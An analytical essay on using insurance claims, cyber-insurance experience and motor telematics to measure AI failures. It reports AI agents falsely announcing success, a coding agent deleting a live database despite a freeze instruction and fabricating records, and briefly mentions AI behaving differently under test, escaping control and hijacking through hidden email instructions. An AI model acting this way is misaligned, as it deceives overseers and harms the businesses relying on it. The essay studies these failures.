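Insurers pay 18 claims for each model, although model A fails twice as often as model B. If the claims cost the same on average, insurers lose nothing by treating the models alike. A safety researcher who compared the models by their number of claims would wrongly conclude that they were equally reliable.

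Trends in claims can also mislead. If A's users bought better monitoring and noticed 60% of its failures, A's claims would double to 36 even though the model had not changed. If insurers then raised deductibles so that only 20% of losses exceeded them, claims would fall back to 18.

### Working back from claims to failures

In principle, a researcher could reverse the calculation. Multiplying A's five percentages shows that 0.18% of its failures become paid claims, so 18 paid claims imply 10,000 failures (18 ÷ 0.0018). Over a million tasks, that is a failure rate of 1%. The researcher would need an estimate of each percentage and the number of tasks. A claim file usually lacks the number of tasks, but a developer's telemetry could supply it.

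The last percentage is the easiest to find, because insurers know which reports they rejected. A researcher who could see all 30 reports, including the 12 rejected ones, could calculate it directly. A deployer's own accounts could show how many losses fell below the deductible and how many larger ones it did not report. Someone would have to follow up a sample of noticed failures to estimate how many led to a loss.

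The share of failures that anyone notices is harder to measure, but a deployer could plant known errors and count how many its staff catch. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar method for automatic checks. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent and deliberately breaks parts of the system to see whether the checks respond. One of these tests revealed 67 checks that had passed for months without checking anything.

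Even if the researcher knew all five percentages exactly, 18 claims could come from anywhere between about 6,000 and 16,000 failures, because the number of claims varies by chance. If each percentage could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the estimate could in the worst case be as low as 1,300 or as high as 76,000.

Checking a random sample of tasks would be simpler. Among 10,000 of A's tasks, a reviewer should find about 100 failures, which gives the failure rate without claims data. Claims are more useful for rare, expensive failures. If an error that costs $1 million happens once in 500,000 tasks, a review of 10,000 tasks has a 2% chance of including one. Over the full million tasks, the error would happen about twice, and a business that lost $1 million would probably notice.

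### Failures that look like success

Real models differ at least as much as the invented 30% and 60% in how often they hide a failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the databases they were supposed to update. Eight models attempted simulated customer-service tasks and failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with the agent wrongly reporting success, for instance by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. Across all the tasks, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

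In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was only 3%. Advani cautions that this was the only such group, so something else about the tasks might explain the difference.

Some false reports of success come to light, because a customer who never receives a promised refund will eventually ask about it. A customer who receives a refund by mistake probably won't mention it, so claims data would tend to show mistakes that hurt customers sooner than those that cost the business money.

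Whether a business notices a failure also depends on how it monitors its agents. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. A much simpler program that looked at the agents' choice of words did better. When each method flagged 10% of conversations for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge caught 13%. So two retailers using the same agent could notice very different shares of its failures.

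Other kinds of agents also fail in ways that are easy to miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a study by Pandey of seven ways agents fail in real use, in which no standard measure detected more than two. The paper also mentions a system whose accuracy score held steady while the variety of its outputs collapsed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of coding agents. In each failure, the code passed its tests but was insecure. A flaw like that might cost nothing until an attacker found it years later, and the insurer would then probably record a cyber claim.

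Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Wu followed a system in daily use. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system's automatic checks alerted no one. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had more than 4,000 tests. In one incident, a model received error messages instead of the notes it was supposed to summarise. It produced an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, which the system sent out in a routine digest.

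A person discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and noticing that something looked wrong. These figures describe one person's system, and Wu included only failures that started out silent, so they cannot show what share of all failures go unnoticed. They also leave out any failure that nobody had found by the end of the study.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

Some failures do harm without giving anyone a reason to make a claim. Suppose a bank's chatbot steers a million customers to a savings account that pays each of them $4 a year less than a better one. Together they lose $4 million a year, but few will find out and nobody will sue over $4. Lawyers could combine the losses in a class action, but only if they learned of the error.

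Other harms have no obvious defendant. Trout's example is the decline of American newsrooms, which resulted from a combination of changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms. It is unclear whom anyone could sue, or for what. Trout and colleagues say that such diffuse harms do not interest insurers because people cannot sue over them. A researcher studying whether chatbots make people more dependent or worse informed would find almost nothing in claim files.

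Some claims show no sign of AI. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never know AI was involved. The claim file would then describe an ordinary cyberattack.

Policyholders also don't report some losses, and AI exclusions keep others out of claims records. Even when an insurer pays a claim, the payout can understate the harm. In cyber insurance, an insured business recovers only 28% of its losses from the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

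### Near misses

If an AI agent prepares to pay a $4 million invoice from a fraudster and a clerk stops the payment, the business loses nothing and has nothing to claim. Claims records would therefore miss both the agent's mistake, which would have been the same without the clerk, and the evidence that the clerk's check worked.

Claims records leave out near misses, so they can make a good safeguard look useless. Suppose clerks review 100 fraudulent payments and stop 95. The other five lead to losses, and all five claim files show that a clerk approved the payment. A researcher who read only those files might conclude that human review does not work.

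Changes in the law could bring some near misses to insurers' attention. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers be liable, without proof of fault, for harm from events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. An insurer would then hear about a minor injury in an event that nearly became a disaster. Trout and colleagues note that the law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk they took in such an event. But if nobody was harmed, nobody would make a claim. Trout and colleagues want standards that require companies to log near misses, which would create a record even then.

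### Disasters with no claims history

Insurers have no claims history for the worst risks, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone cause mass deaths, and they may never have a useful one. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

Years without a claim would also be weak evidence that disasters are unlikely. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 100 each year, insurers would have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 100, they would need about 300 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

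Insurers of very rare disasters therefore rely on other evidence. Trout describes how nuclear insurers use causal models of how faults and mistakes could combine to produce an accident, and send specialist engineers to inspect power plants. In the United States, the insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers can add a surcharge to a plant's premium after an inspection. The pool's ratings of plants correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, which suggests that the inspectors detect real differences between plants.

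The insurers' overall estimate also held up well, according to Trout. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The Rasmussen Report of 1975, the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time, put the rate at once in 20,000 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the report's rate one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

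This is encouraging but limited evidence that insurers can forecast risk. The study came out two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the premiums' value as a forecast depends on whether insurers set them before the accident. (Trout dates their accuracy to the 1970s at the latest.) Premiums also include more than the expected loss, because insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, as Trout acknowledges elsewhere. If they had charged five times the loss they expected, the same premiums would have implied one accident in 2,000 reactor-years. And because their policies limited payouts, insurers did not have to estimate how bad the worst accident could be.

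Insurers have also completely failed to anticipate some disasters. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. In the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, while property insurers took heavy losses from business closures they had not foreseen. Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and bad at pricing those they have not thought of.

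People have at least anticipated loss of control. Trout argues that AI should be easier to assess than nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply try to make a live system fail, which nobody would do with a reactor. However, engineers in the 1970s understood how a reactor core overheats, while there is no similar agreement on how people would lose control of an AI system. An AI system might also behave well in a test and differently outside it. If insurers took on part of this risk, safety researchers would learn more from the insurers' risk models and inspection reports than from their claims records.

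### How old the records would be

Everyday failures do produce claims, but the records may arrive after the system has changed. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. They warn that valuable claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the ruling came 15 months after the chatbot's wrong answer, or almost two of those cycles.

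A version of a model may last much less than eight months, as OpenAI's week-long update to GPT-4o did. The work agents do is changing too. The tasks they can complete alone are doubling in length about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that pace, the tasks would be 64 times as long after two years. Claims about an agent that answered refund questions would be a poor guide to the failures of one that runs a whole returns department.

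Past claims have failed to predict later ones in cyber insurance. Insurers did not anticipate a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums to keep up. Trout attributes the excess losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which gave attackers new opportunities.

Insurers could share failure data sooner by passing on the first notice of each loss instead of waiting for the claim to close. For the refund agent, that notice came after 22 days. A first notice is enough to count a failure but not to explain it. An explanation, if anyone found one, would come months later.

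### Causes that outlast a model

How long an explanation of a failure stays useful depends on whether the cause was the model or the way it was deployed. Trout and colleagues list a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then produced about 4,000 fake records. The next version of the model may be more or less likely to ignore such an instruction. But a business that lets an agent delete a live database without anyone's approval is at risk whichever model it uses.

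Wu's incidents suggest that many causes are of this lasting kind. The system turned errors into made-up content in only four of the 22, and Wu blames even those mainly on surrounding software that fed the models misleading material. The largest group, eight incidents, involved forgotten steps or diagnostic tools that gave false reassurance. Replacing the model would have fixed few of these problems. But Wu built the system and classified the causes without an independent check, and a system that does riskier work might fail for different reasons.

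A fix outside the model can also work for many models. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests what agents do when an online service returns data that looks valid but is wrong. Without protection, they gave wrong answers in 74% of tests. When the software around the agent withheld the suspect data, the figure fell to 1.7%, and no model exceeded 4%. The agents avoided mistakes by declining to answer, so the businesses using them would still have unfinished work.

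Cyber insurance offers some support for the same idea. Attackers constantly changed their methods, yet insurers came to agree on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. Trout takes this as evidence that lasting safeguards exist for fast-changing risks. An equivalent for AI agents might be to give each one only the permissions its task requires. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need this as a minimum standard.

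Even some patterns in the models' own behaviour last for a while. Advani trained a program to spot false reports of success using conversations with models from 2024, and tested it on models from 2026. It scored between 0.68 and 0.73, compared with about 0.83 for a program trained on the newer models and tested on unfamiliar tasks. The older data was less useful, but the program trained on it still did clearly better than guessing.

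Records of past failures help more with preventing repeats than with predicting new failures. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would wholly or partly block a repeat in 13 cases. Claims records would probably have the same strength and weakness, with a longer delay.

An insurer could test which causes of loss persist across model changes by tracking policyholders that switch to a newer model but keep the same permissions and human review. Losses from excessive permissions should continue at roughly the same rate per task, while losses from the model's own mistakes should rise or fall. The insurer would need many claims to see this, because a drop from 18 claims in the year before the switch to 12 in the year after could easily be due to chance.

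## Did cyber insurance produce useful data about security failures?

Insurers have sold standalone cyber policies since around 2000, and by 2020 at least four million American firms had cover, twice as many as in 2016, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). Insurers learned a fair amount about what attacks cost but much less about how attackers got in, partly because the lawyers they appointed kept the findings from being written down.

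### Why early data covered stolen personal records

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and other states followed. No similar laws covered espionage, attacks that knock a website offline, or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that most victims of those attacks kept quiet because they feared bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators. Insurers could roughly estimate how often personal data leaked but had little basis for pricing anything else, so most early cyber policies covered only data breaches.

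Even for breaches, the laws required only limited information. If a retailer lost 50,000 customer records, its notice might give the date and the kind of data, but not whether the attacker had guessed a password or exploited a server that nobody had updated.

At first, insurers had little financial reason to study security failures. In the late 1990s they paid out only about 10% of premiums in claims, according to a summary of an interview with the cyber insurance researcher Daniel Woods on the website of Team Cymru, a security company. An insurer with $1 million in premiums would have paid $100,000 in claims, so halving its customers' losses would have saved it $50,000. During the later surge in ransomware, some insurers reportedly paid out more than 130% of premiums. At 130%, halving losses would have saved the same insurer $650,000.

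The breach laws also made it easier to sue, because people now knew that a company had lost their data. A later California privacy law lets each person claim $100 to $750, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. If the retailer's 50,000 customers all lived in California, they could claim between $5 million and $37.5 million in total. The law firm says breach lawsuits have risen dramatically since 2020 and suggests this law is one reason. A company facing such a suit has good reason to worry about any document that explains what it did wrong.

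### How lawyers came to run the investigations

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence of what happened next. It draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The interviewees came from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers.

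When a policyholder calls a cyber insurer's hotline after an attack, a law firm typically answers and recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's approved list to work out how the attacker got in. The lawyer then helps draw up a contract stating that the investigation's purpose is to support legal advice. The forensic firm can ask the policyholder's IT staff for logs directly, but the lawyer usually joins any conversation about mistakes in the policyholder's security. At the end of the investigation, the lawyer decides whether the forensic firm writes a report.

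This arrangement is meant to secure two legal protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including communications with experts the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If either applies, people suing the company generally cannot make it hand over the forensic report.

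A few law firms strongly influence what gets written down. Woods and colleagues examined 24 insurers' published lists of approved firms. Four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers, and one of them worked with 80% of the insurers. Forensic firms depend on such lawyers for future work, and one investigator said they were more afraid of the lawyers than of the client.

### Reports that nobody writes

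None of the 23 breach lawyers in the main set of legal interviews always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to avoid reports, so insurers were sending cases to the lawyers least likely to produce the data that insurers lacked.

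Lawyers also shape the reports that do get written. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Many lawyers also keep recommendations out of reports, because if a report lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, its failure to make the other six could become evidence of negligence after a later attack.

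The surviving reports are not a representative sample. Several lawyers said they were less likely to request a report when the company's security had been very poor. Suppose poor security caused 80 of 100 breaches, and lawyers requested reports on 5% of those and 40% of the other 20. Only four of the resulting 12 reports would describe poor security. A researcher who read all 12 would conclude that poor security caused a third of breaches, instead of 80%.

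Insurers rarely receive the forensic reports. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw them in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Instead, lawyers answer insurers' factual questions by phone. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. Another person in the industry complained that details got garbled as they passed from the forensic firm to the company and then to the lawyer.

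Insurers accept this partly because they often pay for the lawsuit as well as the investigation. If a company lost its legal protection by sharing a report with its insurer, the insurer could end up paying a larger settlement. Some insurers also feared losing customers if they demanded more. Pricing staff wanted the reports more than claims staff did, and one interviewee admitted that most insurers didn't know how to read them. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter overhauled the insurer's pricing model from personal judgement, "not from real data".

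Organisations with more leverage do get forensic reports. A foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the insured company handed it over. The payment card industry requires companies that lose card data to hire a certified investigator and share the findings. An AI insurer could put a similar condition in its policies, though it might lose customers to rivals without one.

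These interviews are good evidence of what lawyers and investigators do, but weaker evidence of how it affects security. Woods and colleagues did not trust participants to judge that effect reliably, partly because few people like to blame their own profession. The study also mainly describes American practice up to early 2022.

### The rulings behind the silence

Lawyers became much more cautious after a case against the bank Capital One. In 2019 a breach exposed the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the security controls that had failed, and the steps the bank should take.

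Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. The bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The court noted that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical staff and managers. Both facts probably made the report more useful for preventing another breach, but they weakened the case for keeping it confidential.

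In 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a report on its own breach. Clark Hill said it had run one investigation for business purposes and a separate one for its lawyers. According to Clifford Chance (2021), the court found that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement" to avoid disclosure, and noted that it had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a blog post by Dissent (2025), lists later rulings involving the companies Rutter's and McMenamins, and passes on Greenberg Traurig's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm.

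Courts do not always order disclosure. JD Supra describes a case in which the credit agency Experian kept Mandiant's report on a 2015 breach confidential. The retailer Target also protected an investigation run by its lawyers, which took place alongside a separate one for the card industry. But a lawyer who can't predict the ruling can avoid the risk by having no report written. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards.

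This caution may do more harm than good, because most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents do, and 10 of those suits reach the stage where claimants can demand documents. A law firm that prevented all 1,000 reports would protect at most 10 companies and leave the other 990 without a written account of what went wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigation records whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring companies to disclose specified evidence about the attack.

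### Would AI insurance go the same way?

Schwarcz and Wolff argued in 2025 that many AI risks would give insurers the same problems, since most AI mistakes go unreported. They made an exception for accidents such as driverless car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be common enough to model.

They also doubt that insurers will assess AI systems thoroughly. Cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires, which often miss how a company has set up its safeguards. A company can truthfully report that it makes backups even if nobody has checked whether they work. Similarly, a retailer could tell an AI insurer that a person approves every payment its agent makes, without mentioning that this person approves 500 an hour. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments short, and an insurer that asks for more may lose business.

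The lack of agreement on which AI safeguards work makes this worse. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers facing greater liability for AI might respond by turning to lawyers and symbolic safeguards, which would reduce what policyholders owe without making their systems safer.

Trout, a research fellow at the AI insurer AIUC, replied in January 2026 that cyber insurers had begun to solve these problems. Many now supplement annual questionnaires by continuously scanning policyholders' systems for weaknesses and getting information from cloud providers. Trout wants AI insurers to start with agreed safeguards, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication, and to test systems by trying to make them fail.

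Scanning could avoid part of the problem with lawyers, because the insurer collects the data before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer scans 10,000 policyholders and finds that 1,000 have left a remote-access service open to the internet. Over the next year, 30 of those 1,000 make a claim, compared with 90 of the other 9,000. The insurer can calculate these rates, 3% and 1%, without seeing a forensic report. It still would not know whether closing the service would prevent two-thirds of the first group's claims, because companies that leave it open may be careless in other ways.

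An AI agent's most important weaknesses may not be visible from outside. A scan could find a customer-service chatbot on a retailer's website, but it probably couldn't show whether the chatbot can issue refunds without approval. An AI insurer would need the retailer or the model's developer to share that information.

Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, thinks compulsory disclosure would remedy the lawyers' secrecy, and cites breach notification laws as a success. The interview study suggests that such laws need to be more specific. State breach laws were already in force when lawyers told investigators not to write reports. Companies could notify their customers as required without recording the cause of the breach. California's AI law could have the same result, because it requires developers to provide only a short statement of what happened.

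Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurers copy cyber insurance's hotlines and panels of lawyers, which could also bring the same problem to AI insurance. They recognise this danger and want governments to change court rules so that companies have less reason to hide what they find. Without such changes, the same law firms could handle AI failures the same way. Lawyers have already extended their role like this in cyber insurance. They took charge of investigations because of lawsuits over personal data, then kept that role in ransomware cases, which are less likely to end in court.

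### What the claims data did show

Cyber claims have been most useful for measuring costs. NetDiligence (2021), a cyber risk company, promotes an annual study based on insurance claims. Schwarcz and colleagues cite the study's 2022 edition as showing that business disruption from ransomware costs more than litigation does. The 2020 edition showed that litigation costs were much higher for large companies than for small ones. These findings help insurers set prices and limits, and could help a company decide whether to spend more on backups or legal advice.

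Using claims to find out which safeguards work is harder, because the insurer needs to know which ones were in place when the attack happened. Woods and colleagues suggest using forensic reports to link claims to missing safeguards, but insurers rarely have the reports. Some cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers offer these discounts because they expect fewer losses or want to attract careful customers, but the discounts don't show how much any one safeguard reduces the risk.

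Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that cyber insurers reduce losses. The first is the difference between insurers' loss ratios (claims and related legal costs as a share of premiums). In American regulators' data on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups for 2018 to 2024, the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29%, and their ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the groups in the lowest and highest quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that some insurers had fewer and smaller claims because they chose customers and controlled losses better.

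But the quarters are defined by the loss ratios themselves, so some gap is inevitable. If 20 insurers had equally secure customers and an expected loss ratio of 60% each, and luck moved those ratios with a standard deviation of 30 points, the five luckiest would average about 24% and the five unluckiest about 96%. That gap of roughly 73 points is almost the same as the real one in 2020, though nobody knows whether luck matters that much for large insurers. A better test would take the best insurers in one year and see whether they also did better in the next.

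The wider gap in 2020 is not conclusive either. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40% while premiums stayed the same, a 53-point gap would have grown to 74 points without any insurer improving relative to the others.

Prices also affect the loss ratio. An insurer that pays $4 million in claims has a loss ratio of 40% if it collects $10 million in premiums and 25% if it collects $16 million. Trout and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that accurate pricing alone cannot explain differences this large. But an insurer can also lower its ratio by turning away risky customers. Those companies may then suffer the same attacks without insurance, which would lower the insurer's losses without reducing the total harm.

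The other evidence is a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. Insurance may not have caused this difference. Businesses that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, insurers may reject applicants with the weakest defences, and the mix of insured businesses could have changed over the four years.

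Growth rates also don't show which group lost more. Suppose the average insured business's losses rose from €100,000 to €170,000, while the average across the economy rose from €20,000 to €70,000. Those increases match the survey's percentages, but insured businesses would still be losing more than twice as much. To isolate the effect of insurance, a researcher would have to compare similar businesses before and after some of them bought it. Insurance could even be harmful in some cases, because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom.

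### Pooled claims and compulsory reports

For most of this period, each insurer knew only about its own claims. In 2021 several major insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines their data and shares its analysis with members. This should make it easier to notice an attack that causes two or three claims at each of several insurers. Outside researchers gain little from the analysis unless the insurers publish it. Pooling also cannot recover a cause that no insurer recorded, such as how an attacker got in before a customer paid a ransom.

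American insurance regulators publish some market-wide figures from a cyber supplement that insurers file with their annual accounts. Trout and colleagues' charts of regulators' data show policies in force, premiums and loss ratios. The number of policies provides a rough denominator, but the policy and premium figures exclude insurers based outside the United States. The charts also don't show how attackers got in or which safeguards failed. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect similar totals for AI insurance, which could show whether AI claims were becoming more expensive, but not why.

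Governments have begun to require more reports from the victims themselves. American securities rules make listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires reports from important industries. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to report major attacks to the federal government. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected this reporting to start in 2026, which would be 23 years after California's breach law took effect. They argue that it could have started 20 years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers and other companies would collect the data.

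### Where AI failures are easier to study

AI insurance shares some of cyber insurance's difficulties. Many businesses depend on a few suppliers, the technology changes quickly, and a company that explains a failure may help someone sue it. But attackers cause almost all cyber incidents and change their methods when defences improve, whereas many AI failures are accidents. If a retailer fixes a refund agent that makes mistakes whenever a purchase date is missing, nobody is looking for another way to trigger those mistakes. Records of accidental failures may therefore stay useful for longer than records of attacks, at least until the system changes.

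There are exceptions, such as criminals who hide instructions in an email to take control of an AI agent. Trout also notes that the comparison would change if AI systems schemed against the people who built them. An AI system that behaved differently when it recognised a test would be a moving target, like a human attacker.

Trout and colleagues add that data on AI mistakes is often less sensitive than cybersecurity data. A description of an unrepaired security weakness can help the next attacker, and records of a breach may contain personal information. An AI agent's error rate usually reveals neither, so companies could share it more safely. Sharing it could still embarrass a company or help a customer who was suing it. The risk of helping people who sued was the main reason lawyers kept cyber findings out of writing.

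The biggest advantage may be that investigators can repeat many AI failures. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that evidence of a cyberattack can disappear while investigators wait for a lawyer's permission to request it. With an AI agent, investigators can rerun the task, such as the retailer's refunds, if they have the right model and something close to the original instructions and tools.

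The retailer's lawyers might refuse to share the agent's instructions and tools, or object to any rerun, because a claimant could demand the results too. An outside researcher could still build a similar agent on the same model and look for the same mistake, but would first need to know that it had happened.

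## What have motor telematics and motor claims taught safety researchers?

A cyber insurer can scan a policyholder's systems for weaknesses, but it seldom sees how people use them day to day. Car insurers can come closer to observing everyday use. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the American market offered to measure how their customers drove, and they had enough claims to check whether the measurements predicted claims.

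Telematics continuously records exposure, such as miles driven, and risky behaviour, such as harsh braking, while claims record only losses. A researcher with both can check whether the drivers who brake hardest go on to have the most crashes.

### How a driving score works

A device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records when the car moves, how fast it goes and how sharply it brakes. Software turns these recordings into a score. An invented formula might give a driver 1 point per 100 miles, 3 for each harsh stop, 2 for each hour of night driving and 4 for each hour at high speed. Someone who drove 600 miles in a month with two harsh stops, and never at night or at high speed, would score 12. A nurse with the same mileage and braking who drove 20 hours at night would score 52, without handling the car any worse.

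An insurer doesn't mind that such a score mixes exposure with behaviour, because it wants to predict how many claims a driver will make in the next six months, and people who drive more usually crash more. A safety researcher who wants to know how well somebody drives would need separate figures for mileage and harsh stops.

Researchers can test a driver's score by comparing it with later claims. Jin and Vasserman (2021) did this in *Buying Data from Consumers*, using an unnamed large American insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. (The Geneva Association helped fund the research, but the right to publish did not depend on the results.) New customers could plug in a device that tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking for up to six months. They got a small discount immediately and, depending on their score, a larger discount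 or a surcharge later.

In the six months after the monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers made 60% fewer liability claims per driver than customers who had not completed it, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more.

An insurer could not have quickly sorted these drivers by their claims alone. The average driver in the data had a liability claim about once in ten years. If claims arrive at random, that driver has a 61% chance of having none in five years, and a driver with twice that claim rate still has a 37% chance. Harsh stops happen much more often than crashes, so a few months of data on them can be more informative than years of claims. When Jin and Vasserman also took each driver's claims into account, the score's predictive power hardly changed.

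The score predicts which drivers will crash, without explaining why a particular crash happened. Adjusters at this insurer did not use monitoring data when handling a claim, even if the device was in the car at the time.

### What happened when drivers knew they were being measured

Monitored drivers made fewer claims than other customers, perhaps because monitoring made them drive more safely or because safer drivers were more willing to sign up. To separate these explanations, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring. They then subtracted the change over the same period among customers who had not completed monitoring, to account for any general rise or fall in claims.

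Claims were 23% lower during the monitored six months than afterwards. The average participant had the device in the car for only 142 days of that time, so a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by about 30%. Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when nobody was using a device, and found no such difference between the groups, which makes it less likely that an unrelated trend produced the result.

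In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 people than similar unmonitored drivers. About nine of those 14 (64%) are due to people driving better while monitored, and the other five are due to safer drivers being more likely to sign up.

Why they drove better is less clear. The device could beep when it recorded a harsh stop, and drivers got text messages and could look up their trips online. They also had money at stake and knew the insurer was monitoring them. The study cannot separate these influences, so it doesn't show whether feedback would work without a discount. The 30% also may not apply to everyone, since people who declined might have been less able to change their habits.

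For researchers, the return to worse driving afterwards may matter as much as the improvement, because a failure rate measured under monitoring can understate the rate under ordinary conditions. If a retailer's staff checked its AI agent's refunds more carefully while an insurer was collecting data, the insurer would record fewer losses than the agent would cause once staff went back to their usual checks.

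### Would an insurer collect the data if it had to share them?

The insurer in the study did not share its driving scores, so rivals had to price the same drivers from their age, car, address and accident record. Jin and Vasserman built a model of how drivers choose insurers and used it to simulate a law requiring the insurer to give its scores to competitors. The table compares the result with what the insurer actually did, and with the prices that would have earned it the most if it could keep the data private. Dollar amounts are per driver per year.

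| | What the insurer did | Most profitable prices, data kept private | Compulsory sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the market who are monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Discount for signing up | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Insurer's profit | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Gain to consumers | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Total gain to consumers and insurers | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

The insurer pays for monitoring upfront, through sign-up discounts and devices. It recovers the money later by charging the safe drivers it keeps slightly more than their risk justifies. If rivals can see the monitoring scores, they can offer those drivers a better deal. The insurer then earns less from each safe driver it finds, so it spends less on finding them.

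In the simulation, compulsory sharing reduces monitoring by almost a quarter compared with the level at the insurer's most profitable prices. But the insurer wasn't charging those prices. Compared with what actually happened, compulsory sharing slightly increases monitoring and leaves consumers slightly better off. So the simulation supports the argument that sharing weakens the incentive to collect data, but it does not show that a sharing law would have left this market with less data than it had. It assumes that rivals would trust the scores completely and would not start their own monitoring programmes.

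The damage comes from rivals learning how risky each customer is. An AI insurer that had paid to monitor a retailer's refund agent would face the same problem if a competitor learned that this agent rarely made mistakes. The insurer would lose much less by telling researchers that an unnamed customer's agent had approved refunds whenever a purchase date was missing. Jin and Vasserman did not simulate this kind of sharing.

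They suggest treating the data somewhat like a patent, with a short period of exclusive use followed by sharing. If AI loss data goes out of date as quickly as Trout and colleagues expect, the exclusive period could perhaps last only six months.

### Pooling claims by car model

Car insurers keep their customers' driving scores private, but many pool their claims data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests cars and studies road safety, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), collects the claims data. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, HLDI dates from 1972 and gets data from insurers with over 85% of the American private car insurance market. Insurers and their trade associations fund both institutes, according to IIHS's *Member groups*.

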